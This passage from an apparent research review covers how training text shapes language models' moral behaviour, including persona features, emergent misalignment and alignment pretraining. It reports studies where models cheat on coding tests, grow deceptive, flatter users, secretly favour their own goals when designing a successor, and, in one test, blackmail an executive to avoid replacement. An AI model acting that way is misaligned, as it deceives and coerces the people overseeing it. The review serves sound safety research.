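Reinforcement learning produced it too. Those experiments gave the model, o3-mini, no samples of bad advice. It wrote its own answers and received higher scores for inaccurate ones. A score contains far too little information to teach a model what a villain is like, so Wang and colleagues suggest that training drew on a representation the model already had. In its written reasoning, o3-mini sometimes mentioned taking on a different character, such as a "bad boy" persona.

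### Features for bad characters

Wang and colleagues looked for such a representation by training a sparse autoencoder on the activations GPT-4o produced for some of its pretraining text. Of the autoencoder's 2.1 million features, they examined the 1,000 whose activity increased most in misaligned models, and then steered GPT-4o with each one.

The most powerful feature, named "toxic persona", responded most strongly in ordinary web text to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. Its activity also separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

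These results support the view that a model learns moral traits in bundles, since a single feature connects bad car advice with bank robbery. But there seem to be several bundles. Many of the other influential features concerned sarcasm and satire, and different features led to different kinds of misconduct. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas one of the sarcasm features increased factual errors. A model may therefore give terrible advice because it is imitating either a criminal or someone sarcastic.

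Other experiments found limits to the effect:

- Mild misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health advice was wrong, but flawed code had to make up three-quarters of the programming examples.
- Models trained on flawed answers written by people gave misaligned answers less than 1 per cent of the time, once the researchers excluded models that had become incoherent.
- Models that learned to cheat on programming tests scored zero for misalignment on the 44 prompts, although they became more deceptive in other tests.

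The second finding matters most for pretraining, because pretraining text is full of ordinary human mistakes. It fits the persona account, since an honest mistake is poor evidence of malice. But the machine-written errors were also more uniform and deliberate, which alone might explain the difference.

The misalignment was also easy to reverse. About 120 examples of secure code reduced it to 0.1 per cent in the model trained on insecure code, and a similar amount of good health advice reduced it to 0.5 per cent. This makes more sense if training on insecure code had changed which existing character the model was playing than if it had rebuilt the model's values from scratch.

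### When one voice affects the others

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* that a model keeps its voices only partly apart, so bad behaviour learned in one role can appear in another. They trained a small Qwen model to comply with harmful requests, without any instruction about its role, and it then complied every time. When they added an instruction to refuse such requests, it still complied with 26.2 per cent of them, while the original model complied with none.

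Zhao and colleagues propose that a default persona influences all the others, so that a behaviour spreads further if the model learns it in a role close to that default. They tested this on 120 fine-tuned models, using 15 different instructions to set the role and four behaviours: flattering the user, cheating on coding tasks, reasoning briefly and mentioning goblins. For each model they measured how narrowly the behaviour had spread:

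Δ = (rate in the training role) − (average rate in other roles)

A model that mentions goblins in 90 per cent of its answers in the training role and 30 per cent elsewhere has a Δ of 60 points. Before training, the researchers measured how far the activations for each role were from those for the default. The greater that distance, the more the behaviour stayed in the role it was trained in, with average correlations of 0.72 for the Qwen model and 0.59 for a Llama model.

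The researchers then moved one role closer to the default by training the model to answer under a "playful" instruction as it would without the instruction. When the model later learned flattery in the playful role, the flattery spread much more widely, and Δ fell from 26.0 to 5.6. This is stronger evidence than the correlations because the researchers changed the distance themselves.

*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) looks at spread between subjects instead of roles. Across several model families, the rate at which a persona appeared in a new subject often followed a simple relationship with its rate in the subject used for training:

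Φ⁻¹(rate in new subject) = a · Φ⁻¹(rate in training subject) + b

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. For instance, with a = 0.8 and b = −0.5, a persona that appears in 90 per cent of answers on the training subject would appear in about 70 per cent on the new one. This regular pattern suggests that the traits are linked, though it doesn't show what links them.

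### How much do personas explain?

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. The view at one extreme is that the model has alien goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. Its supporters often draw the model as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster. The view at the other extreme is that the model resembles an operating system that runs characters and has no goals of its own. An intermediate possibility is that post-training creates a simple mechanism for switching between characters. Such a mechanism could keep users talking longer even if none of the characters had that aim.

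One of their experiments counts against the purest version of the operating system view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user promised to ask a probability question if a coin landed heads, or to request a program for poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. The model had to predict how the user's own message continued, so the Assistant's preferences should have been irrelevant. It chose "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Over many versions of the test, the base model gave each outcome a probability of about 50 per cent.

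The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected text that the Assistant was not writing. Marks and colleagues think this could mean the model itself has acquired those preferences, or only that the Assistant's traits leak into other voices. The second explanation would fit Zhao's results. Marks and colleagues also expect much longer post-training could make models less persona-like, although they did not notice this happening in 2025.

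### Emotions shared between characters

Anthropic's study of emotions helps show how a model can represent many characters without separate machinery for each. In dialogues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used one set of directions for the current speaker's emotions and another, almost at right angles to the first, for the other person's. The directions stayed nearly the same when the researchers replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2". The model thus keeps track of who is angry, but uses the same concept of anger for everyone.

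This sharing is one reason the researchers trace the directions mainly to pretraining. They also compared the emotions active just before the Assistant's reply in the base model and in the finished one. The two patterns correlated at 0.83 for neutral prompts and 0.67 for emotionally difficult ones. This comparison assumes each direction means the same thing in both models, because the researchers did not derive a separate set from the base model.

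The direction for "desperate" had a marked effect on the Assistant. In one test, an AI system learns from company emails that it is about to be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed him in 22 per cent of runs. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" direction raised this to 72 per cent, and subtracting the same amount lowered it to zero. A concept that helps a model to predict desperate people in stories can therefore also push a normally well-behaved assistant towards what such people do. (Whether an assistant's stated values govern its actions is a separate question.)

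### Why the good voice isn't automatically the default

If a model has learned what a wise and fair-minded person would say, a prompt or later training can bring out that voice. But the model has also learned the swindler's voice, and the training loss favours neither. Which voice the model uses depends on p(z | x) in the formula at the start of this section, the probability of each kind of speaker given the text so far. For a base model, that probability reflects how often such speakers write and in what settings. A base model will probably continue an unfinished letter to a medical ethics journal in a conscientious voice, but it won't do so for an unfinished post on a forum for pickpockets.

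This may partly explain why base models do well on clear-cut moral items. The prompts in Alizadeh's tests resemble a questionnaire, and people who fill in questionnaires about right and wrong mostly give conventional answers. But a question can also bring out the wrong voice, as TruthfulQA's questions about popular misconceptions show. Before the extra training, Alpaca answered only 39 per cent of these questions truthfully, although it took few examples to draw out better answers.

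Developers have deliberately changed the probabilities in a finished assistant. Anthropic asked the base and post-trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between two activities at a time, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people of their savings. The two versions had similar preferences overall. The main exception was harmful and unsafe tasks, which the post-trained version consistently ranked lower.

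## What happens when the moral content of the training data is changed?

Researchers can test how training text shapes moral judgement by training several models from scratch on text that differs in one respect, such as how much abuse it contains. If the models then differ in what they recognise or choose, the change in the text is the likely cause. This is more direct than comparing two finished models, which usually differ in too many ways to show which part of the text was responsible. These experiments alter billions of tokens, whereas Reblitz-Richardson's comparison of fairy tales with bare moral statements used half a million at most. They are expensive, so the models are small and researchers usually train only one or two copies of each.

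### Adding abusive text

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a mixture of C4 and posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. Every version received the same 20 billion or so tokens of C4, while the share of 4chan text ranged from 0 to 25 per cent in steps of five.

They expected the abuse to make toxicity easier to control, because of what they call entanglement. A model has to represent more features than its activations have dimensions, so the directions for unrelated features overlap. If each feature i has a direction vᵢ of length one, its entanglement is:

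Eᵢ = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| for any other feature j

With three features in a two-dimensional space, even the best spacing leaves each with an entanglement of 0.5. Suppose that in a real model, the directions for toxicity and medical language have a dot product of 0.8. Steering that subtracts one unit of toxicity will also subtract 0.8 units of medical language, and the model will get worse at discussing illness.

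Rare features seem to be the most affected by this crowding. Li and colleagues trained tiny networks with four dimensions on sequences with 12 features to represent. Features that were rare in the training text were more entangled than the others. As the researchers added examples of them, their entanglement fell towards the others' average of about 0.8.

The OLMo models showed a similar but modest effect. Li and colleagues trained probes on each attention head to recognise toxic statements about minority groups. The probes for the model with 25 per cent 4chan text were about one percentage point more accurate on average than those for the model trained only on C4. This average hides a more useful difference, which is that the 4chan model had more heads with very accurate probes. Steering works best on those heads, so the researchers steered 30 of them in each model and measured the toxicity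 of its writing from 0 to 100:

| Pretraining text | Steering | Toxicity, prompts about minority groups | Toxicity, prompts from web text | Next-token loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
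| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the 4chan model was more toxic than the C4 model, as expected. With steering, it was less toxic than the C4 model steered at the same strength. But strong steering also damaged its predictions more, so the fairest comparison is between settings with similar loss. The 4chan model with medium steering had about the same loss as the C4 model with strong steering. The 4chan model's writing was much less toxic on the first set of prompts (8.2 against 19.8) and slightly more toxic on the second (14.3 against 13.3).

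The steered models were least toxic at a share of 10 per cent. At higher shares their toxicity rose again, but it stayed below that of the steered C4 model. The benefit also appeared after a common form of post-training that uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. On the prompts about minority groups, the C4 model then had a toxicity of 38.9 and the 10 per cent model 27.5. After training on sample answers alone, the gap was much smaller (39.3 and 37.6).

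Part of the improvement may come from the 4chan models having trained on more text in total and more informal conversation, rather than from the abuse itself. Training a model on an equal quantity of friendly forum chat would be a good control. The measure of toxicity is also narrow. Perspective API, the commercial classifier used, detects insults, threats and obscenity, and would probably give a low toxicity score to a courteous essay against letting women vote. The experiment supports the idea that a model needs examples of abuse to represent abuse well. It is reasonable to guess that a model also needs examples of betrayal or exploitation to recognise those.

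### Removing harmful text

Li's results are consistent with *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, which found that filtering out toxic text made models worse at recognizing toxicity. Its 28 models had 1.5 billion parameters each. Training on data from an "inverse" filter, which removed the least toxic documents, gave the best recognition on every test. All the models were trained further on labelled examples before the tests, but this did not make up for the toxic text that filtering had removed.

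Books made up only 7 per cent of one collection, but leaving them out reduced a model's toxic writing by about 6 per cent and its recognition of toxicity by 1.3 per cent. Leaving out academic papers, a larger share of the collection, did not change recognition. Books contained more profanity and abuse than the other sources, but they were also among the best written. A filter that removed every document with offensive language would therefore remove many novels, which show cruelty together with its consequences.

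Removing harmful text still improves what a model writes. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) tested this on BabyLMs, very small models trained on roughly as many words as a child hears. Removing all the toxic sentences, 3.4 per cent of the total, reduced social bias significantly, and by more than removing the same number of harmless sentences did. Having another language model rewrite the toxic sentences politely made little difference. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) estimates which individual tokens in the training text contribute to toxic output and suppresses their influence, which reduced toxicity by up to a factor of ten.

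These results don't contradict Li's, since Li's unsteered models also became more abusive as the share of 4chan text rose. Removing abusive text from the training data helps developers who want a base model that rarely writes abuse, but it is a drawback if the model must later recognise abuse or if they plan to suppress abuse by steering or post-training.

A model trained only on safe text can also behave badly when asked for something harmful. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. One was trained only on safe text. The others also received material derived from harmful web pages, starting at the beginning of training, 20 per cent of the way through or 60 per cent of the way through. Some of this material explained why the behaviour on the page was dangerous,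 and some consisted of requests for harmful help followed by refusals. With ordinary text generation, the model trained only on safe text was the most likely to continue a harmful prompt harmfully.

Sam and colleagues had rewritten the harmful pages, so this is evidence for exposing models to wrongdoing along with an explanation of it. They also found that probes separated safe from harmful text more cleanly in models that had received the material earlier. But those models also received more of the material, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of timing from that of quantity.

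### Good and bad examples of AI behaviour

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) changed only the portrayal of AI systems in the training text. They suspected that a model trained on a lot of writing about scheming machines would predict that an AI assistant schemes, and would then scheme when playing the assistant.

One study compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first used ordinary web text. The second used the same kind of text after filtering out hostile portrayals of non-human minds and most discussion of AI, which removed about 9 per cent of the documents. The other two used ordinary text plus synthetic articles, stories and lectures, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. These documents showed AI systems behaving well under pressure for one model and badly for the other.

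The test had 4,174 questions with two possible actions. In one, an AI system is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. Tice and colleagues held back the other 1,503 questions to see whether the effect would spread. The base models, told that they were AI assistants, chose the misaligned action this often:

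| Change to the training text | Questions with matching documents | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

The drop from 45 to 9 per cent is partly a result of training on the tested situations, because the model had seen thousands of documents about each one. The drop from 40 to 6 per cent is better evidence, but Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions from texts about AI safety, so the situations were probably similar in style and theme.

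The bad examples had little effect. Random choices would give 50 per cent, so a model that chooses the misaligned action 51 per cent of the time has no clear preference for it. Adding good examples worked much better than filtering, and adding them to the filtered text worked about as well as adding them to ordinary text. Tice and colleagues point out that many of the good examples describe an AI system considering a harmful action and rejecting it. A model trained on them learns about both the harmful option and the right response, while the filtered model learns little about either.

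All four models then went through the same post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on good examples. The model trained on bad examples also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. This resembles Li's finding that exposure to abuse makes a model easier to correct, which Tice and colleagues offer only as a possible explanation.

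The good examples lowered the average score on general ability tests by two to four percentage points. They also did not protect the model against emergent misalignment.

### Adding moral commentary

Minder and colleagues left the harmful text in place and added moral commentary to it. They took the documents that their safety classifier had marked as harmful and an equal quantity of benign ones, together about 10 per cent of the collection. They gave another language model the beginning of each document and a "constitution" of 35 articles on subjects such as dignity, honesty and harm. The model wrote a short first-person reflection, which the researchers inserted at a random point in the document. If someone boasted in a forum post about overcharging a confused neighbour, for instance, the inserted comment might be that this exploits the neighbour's trust.

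The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up about half a per cent of the training text. A special marker preceded each reflection and later the assistant's replies too. The aim was to create one persona with known values during pretraining, then attach the assistant to it during post-training.

Results from models with 1.7 billion parameters came first, and larger runs followed in August 2026. Minder and colleagues used two main tests of values. One asks which of four actions fits the constitution, without showing it to the model. The other consists of dilemmas that the training did not target, such as whether an AI system should report fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug. After identical post-training, the models with reflections compared with those trained on ordinary text as follows:

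| Measure | 1.7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution test, ordinary text | 26% | 55.2% |
| Constitution test, with reflections | 37% | 66.7% |
| Reduction in risky choices on the dilemmas | 2.2 points | 18.2 points |

Guessing would score 25 per cent on the constitution test, so the small model trained on ordinary text had learned almost nothing the test could detect. The results from the larger models are much stronger, but they are early findings from a new method.

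The larger base models barely differed before post-training. On the constitution test, the model with reflections scored 52.1 per cent and the ordinary model 49.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the dilemmas, they were 2.8 points apart. A clear gap appeared only after both had trained on 300,000 conversations with answers in the same reflective style as the commentary. When Minder and colleagues used ordinary answers to the same prompts instead, the reflections gave little extra benefit on the dilemmas.

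The commentary therefore seems to have taught the base model a particular voice that post-training could bring out, as the persona account predicts, without making that voice the model's default. Minder and colleagues go further and conclude that post-training cannot give a model values it did not learn in pretraining. Their experiments tested only a few versions of one fairly simple kind of post-training, which is too little to support such a general claim.

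### Commentary compared with removal

Minder and colleagues also varied the reflections, using the smaller model. When they used neutral summaries of the documents instead, the constitution score was close to that of the model trained on ordinary text, so the benefit did not come simply from adding well-written sentences. Reflections in the third person did no better. Adding reflections to only the harmful documents, or only the benign ones, also weakened the effect.

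In one variation, the researchers kept the harmful documents as context for the reflections but did not train the model to predict them. The resulting model's constitution score was again close to the ordinary model's. This suggests that a model gains more from commentary if it also learns to predict the text being commented on. But the evidence is weak, because scores at this size ranged only from about chance to 37 per cent.

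Removing the documents classified as harmful did not improve choices on the dilemmas at the larger size, but the classifier identified harm poorly. When Claude Opus 4.6 reread 975 documents that the classifier had given the worst possible score, it confirmed 2.7 per cent as severely harmful and judged 61 per cent benign. The false alarms included safety data sheets and computer code. Because the filter removed mostly harmless text, the result is weak evidence about what would happen if developers removed real cruelty or fraud.

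Tice's comparison is better evidence that adding good material has more effect than removing bad material, because it used the same test for both and the difference was large. The comparison also concerns only how AI systems behave. None of these experiments removed, for example, all defences of racism from a model's training text and then tested how the model judged racism.

Mendu and colleagues found far more web pages that discuss hate and violence than pages that promote them. Many news reports, court judgments and advice columns, much like the synthetic reflections, describe an act and then its victims or what was wrong with it. If such explanations help, they could be part of the reason that models learn sound judgements from unfiltered text, although Minder's results suggest that ordinary text can be improved on.

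### Early and late changes

Tice's and Minder's results differ on when the added material should appear. In Tice's experiment, a model given good examples only in the last billion tokens of training chose the misaligned action 15.2 per cent of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2 per cent for a model given ten times as many examples spread throughout training. In Minder's larger models, adding reflections only at the end did not improve performance on the dilemmas, while the model given them from the start did 19 points better.

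The difference may come from the tests. Tice's documents described situations very close to many of the questions, so training on them briefly near the end could teach the model what to answer. Minder's dilemmas were further from the training material and required the model to extend its values to new cases. Reflections added late in training did help the model resist attempts to trick it into helping with harmful requests, but that is a more specific skill.

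Models may also lose values more easily when they learn them late. Tidmarsh (2026) gave a model 3,000 synthetic documents about compassion for animals near the end of its training. The model scored 77 per cent on a test of 26 questions, compared with 40 per cent for instruction tuning, and it also became more compassionate towards people. The advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples. Minder's models with early reflections kept their lead on both tests of values after 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching, although every model's scores fell. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to show that timing explains the different results.

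### From small models to large ones

These tests are hard to run on small models. When Minder and colleagues asked their models to answer with a letter, the models picked the first option about 95 per cent of the time. To cancel out this bias, the researchers had to show each question with its options in every position and add up the probabilities for each option. A model that needs this correction before its answers show a preference may have values in only a limited sense.

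The jump from 2.2 to 18.2 points on the dilemmas could mean that moral commentary helps more as models grow, but it could also be partly luck. The comparison between early and late reflections uses only one pair of pretraining runs at each size, because the model with only late reflections was a continuation of the ordinary one, and the model with both was a continuation of the one with early reflections. The published margins of error cover variation between test questions but not between training runs. Tice and colleagues also trained each model once, while Li and colleagues trained two copies.

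Li's effect may shrink in larger models. Their activations have more dimensions, so unrelated features should be less crowded, and a rare feature such as toxicity may not need extra examples to get its own direction. Larger models also train on far more text. Even if only 0.3 per cent of 6 trillion tokens promoted hate or violence, that would be 18 billion tokens, almost as much as all the clean text in Li's experiment. Filtering out half of that text would still leave plenty of examples for a large model to learn from.

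## Is moral knowledge learned in the same way as factual knowledge?

How much text a model needs depends on what it has to learn. A model can't work out that Dante came from Florence, so it has to read it somewhere, probably many times. But it might judge a new kind of betrayal correctly after reading about many other kinds. Researchers have studied how models learn facts much more closely than how they learn morals, and the results on facts suggest where moral learning should be similar and where it might differ.

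### How a model picks up a fact

Models mostly learn the facts that appear often in their training data. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 per cent of questions correctly when roughly 10 documents mentioned both, and more than 55 per cent when roughly 10,000 did.

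Questions about rare facts might simply be harder, so Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, with and without the documents counted as relevant to a sample of questions. Without them, the model was much less accurate on questions that had many such documents in the original data. The document count is only a rough measure, because about 40 per cent of the documents they checked contained nothing relevant to the question.

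Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, followed individual facts. They resumed the pretraining of OLMo models and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars, up to ten times at intervals of 100 steps. Each time a model read a passage, the probability it gave to the right words jumped, then gradually fell back. If R(t) is the share of the improvement that remains t steps after its peak, then:

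R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a · log(t₂/t₁)

The constant a is the rate of forgetting. Each tenfold increase in the number of steps removes about the same share of the improvement. Knowledge of a fact therefore builds up only if the fact appears again before the improvement from its last appearance is gone. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model never learns facts that appear less often than this, however long it trains.

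The models usually forgot a fact slightly more slowly when trained on paraphrases of the passage instead of identical copies. If models learn norms the way they learn facts, this should help moral learning, since people rarely describe two betrayals in the same words.

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained models on biographies of invented people. The models first learned general frequencies, such as how common each university was, then stopped improving for a while before they began to learn facts about individuals. The pause grew almost in proportion to the number of people, and was shorter when some people appeared much more often than others. As soon as the models learned facts about individuals, they also began to give confident false answers about people who were not in the training data.

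Lower loss doesn't guarantee better recall either. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) describes a small Llama model that trained on the same documents 100 times. Its predictions of the text never got worse, but its recall of the facts peaked between the third and fifth pass and then collapsed.

Models also learn to recognise a fact before they can recall it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models could classify a proposed cure as correct or incorrect before they could name the cure. After further training on unrelated facts, their recall collapsed, while their recognition declined more slowly.

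Most moral tests measure recognition, with questions like "Was this wrong?" If moral knowledge follows the same pattern as factual knowledge, a model could pass these tests before it could give good advice about what to do.

Davidson and colleagues then changed the answers in the training text. The models gave the new answer when asked an open question, but they confirmed both the old and new answers when asked about each separately. Something similar could happen when moral opinion changes. Web pages that defend hitting children remain online alongside pages that condemn it, and few of the newer pages mention the older ones. A model trained on both might agree with whichever view the user proposes.

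### Isolated facts and patterns

A birthday follows no pattern, so a model has to store each one separately. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, contrast this with spelling, where the same patterns apply to many words. They prove a lower limit on how often a base model will generate false statements, even if its training text contains no errors:

error rate ≥ 2m − r − δ

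Suppose we use the model's probabilities to sort an even mixture of valid and invalid statements. Then m is the share sorted wrongly, r is the ratio of valid to invalid statements, and δ measures a kind of miscalibration that is usually small after pretraining. If the model has never read about someone, it can do no better than chance on their birthday, so m is 0.5. There are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so r is 1/364. Ignoring δ, the error rate is then at least 99.7 per cent, as we would expect from guessing. A related result is that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

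Moral verdicts mostly follow general patterns, as spelling does. Once a model has learned how promises, harm and consent affect people's judgements, it can apply this to a story nobody has written before, so its success should depend less on how often it has read about that exact situation. But some norms have to be learned individually, like birthdays. Nobody could work out from general principles how long a widow in a particular village should wear black, so we expect models to do badly on customs that few people have written about.

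The timing of learning loosely fits this distinction. In *LensLapse* (2026), a model could complete simple code, idioms and grammatical agreements by step 3,000. It first gave "Tokyo" as its top answer to a factual prompt at step 8,000, but gave other top answers for most of the time between steps 12,000 and 56,000. Reblitz-Richardson's probes detected context-dependent moral status in OLMo-2 1B at about step 5,000. But a probe can detect information before a model can use it in an answer, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

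### Documents that show a procedure

If moral judgement depends on patterns, the most useful documents may be those that show how to reach a verdict. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found evidence of this in mathematics. They estimated how much each of 5 million pretraining documents had affected two models' answers to 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones. The influence of a document x is approximately:

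I(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(x, θ)

In this formula, θ stands for the model's parameters, f for the log-probability of the answer and L for the loss on the document. The gradients ∇f and ∇L show how f and L change as the parameters change, and H describes the curvature of the overall training loss. A high score means giving the document more weight in training would have made the answer more probable.

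For the 7-billion-parameter model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55 per cent of the factual questions but only 7.4 per cent of the mathematical ones. For the 35-billion-parameter model, the figures were 30 per cent and zero. Documents that influenced one calculation also tended to influence others of the same type. For questions about the slope of a line, the most influential documents often contained the formula or code for calculating it.

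The researchers could examine only a small sample of the training text, so they may have missed rare documents that contained the mathematical answers. They consider this unlikely, partly because the documents in their sample that contained answers to some of the steps weren't among the most influential. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) also supports the value of procedures. It reports that training on sequences produced by simple algorithms improved particular reasoning skills, and that the skills that improved varied with the algorithm.

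The method Ruis and colleagues used could also be applied to moral questions, which they did not test. A researcher could give a model twenty stories about broken promises, half of them excusable, and find the training documents that most influenced each verdict. If the model had learned a way of weighing excuses, many of the same documents should influence both kinds of verdict. If it was matching each story to a similar one, as Liu and colleagues would predict, the top documents should mostly describe similar cases with the same verdict. Tracing a model's phrases back to its training text, as researchers have done for OLMo-2's moral answers, can't show which explanation is right because it finds only documents with the same wording.

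I expect language models to learn moral reasoning partly as they learn mathematics, by picking up methods from worked examples. Advice columns and court judgments often work through who suffered, who consented and what the alternatives were. But writers use many methods to reach moral verdicts, whereas there is only one correct way to calculate a slope, apart from differences in presentation. Some of the moral methods are bad. For example, many texts on the web blame the victim.

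### Truth directions and moral directions

Training text contains both falsehoods and bad moral arguments, and models seem to represent internally how these differ from true statements and good arguments. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found a direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. They used only clear, simple statements, such as claims about where cities are.

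Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that prediction would produce such a direction because false claims tend to appear together. A page that includes the claim that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely to include the claim that the Earth is flat, so a model can predict the page better if it encodes that the first claim is false. This explanation resembles the truthful persona hypothesis, but it doesn't require truthful writers to share a style.

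To test the idea, they trained a small network on pairs of claims that were either both true or both random. If a share ρ of the pairs is true and there are many possible answers, knowing which kind of pair it is reading reduces the network's loss on the second claim by:

H(ρ) = −ρ · log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) · log₂(1 − ρ)

This is 1 bit when half the pairs are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99 per cent are. The network learned the distinction even at 99 per cent. It memorised the right answers within about 1,000 batches of training, and a direction separating true from false appeared after about 7,500.

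Llama-3-8B behaved as the theory predicts. The correct ending to a factual statement was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Steering the model towards truth tended to make the correct ending more probable again.

The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. In a collection of news articles, two events from the same article were both labelled "certain-false" about twice as often as expected by chance. But this label marks events that an article presents as not having happened, such as a cancelled meeting, and an accurate report can contain several of those.

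Truth directions may also be less general than they look. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) argues that they depend on a statement's superficial resemblance to familiar text. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) concludes that they mostly do not, which is evidence against the idea that a model's activations reliably record the truth when its answers are wrong.

Liga and colleagues made the closest comparison of moral and factual judgement within the same models. In each of their 14 models, they found a "stance" direction that shifted judgements on moral pairs, pairs about other norms and purely descriptive pairs. The directions they calculated from moral pairs and from other norms had cosine similarities of 0.72 to 0.94, and the direction from descriptive pairs was nearly as close (0.62 to 0.88). This suggests that models use much of the same internal processing to endorse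 moral and descriptive claims. However, they added the direction at the last position in the prompt, just before the answer, so it may mainly control the choice between a positive and a negative word.

A better test would train probes for truth and for right and wrong on the same model, then measure the angle between them and check whether each probe works on the sentences used for the other. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* measured such angles for sentiment, grammar and several other concepts, but not for truth.

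### Popular errors

A model that predicts text well should also reproduce mistakes that many people make. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested this in *TruthfulQA* with 817 questions, on subjects such as health, law and finance, that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The best model answered 58 per cent truthfully, compared with 94 per cent for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, as one would expect if they had become better at imitating popular errors.

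That pattern has since ended. *New improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, an update from the benchmark's creators, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance on a version with two answers per question. Larger base models now seem to do better than smaller ones, though chat models still outperform base models of similar general ability. Larger models may be better at recognising when a text calls for a correct answer. They may also have been trained on more pages that correct the misconceptions, or on the benchmark itself.

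TruthfulQA is no longer a very good test of truthfulness. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a simple classifier on six features of the answers, such as length and number of negative words. It picked out correct answers with 68.9 per cent accuracy without seeing the questions. When they removed the pairs that contributed most to that accuracy, leaving 476 of 790, it fell to 52.2 per cent.

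The same shortcut can mislead a truth probe. Namjoo and colleagues trained probes on nine models' representations of TruthfulQA answers, then tested them on new pairs in which the false answer had the features that usually go with true ones. The probe for one small Llama model was right on only 26.7 per cent of the pairs, well below chance. After training on the cleaned set, it was right on 45 per cent.

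Ethics has popular errors too, such as a prejudice that most writers share. Models' improvement on TruthfulQA gives some reason to hope that larger models will reproduce fewer of these errors, since people also publish criticism of prejudices. But researchers could measure that improvement only because they already agreed on the right answers.

### Do moral claims have fewer checks?

Moral knowledge may be learned differently from factual knowledge because a false factual claim conflicts with many other claims. If a web page says that Dante came from Venice, it contradicts biographies, guidebooks and accounts of his exile from Florence. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that real text also contains logical constraints, such as that nobody is both alive and dead. By contrast, a page that says a husband may read his wife's letters doesn't contradict any map or date.

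This difference is smaller than it seems, because many moral claims conflict with other things people write, while some factual errors, such as a wrong birthday for a minor footballer, contradict almost nothing. Defenders of slavery often claimed that enslaved people were content, which contradicts the accounts of people who escaped. Similarly, if a husband reads his wife's letters, she can write about how it felt, and her account can contradict a claim that it did her no harm.

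The checks on moral claims are weaker than those on factual claims such as Dante's birthplace, because people can make exceptions to their principles. The checks also depend on who can write. Enslaved people often had no chance to learn to write, and farm animals can't write at all. These weaknesses matter because Krestnikov found that training mostly failed to filter out false rules when they were consistent.

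### Do coherent views compete only in ethics?

People can also agree on the facts and still disagree morally. Two people may know the same things about pigs and farms but disagree about eating pork, and each may hold a consistent set of views. Mistakes about dates and places usually don't come from a competing set of consistent views.

Factual text can also be consistent but still wrong. For centuries, doctors explained illness as an imbalance of bodily fluids and bled their patients to correct it. A model trained only on medical books from that time would probably recommend bleeding.

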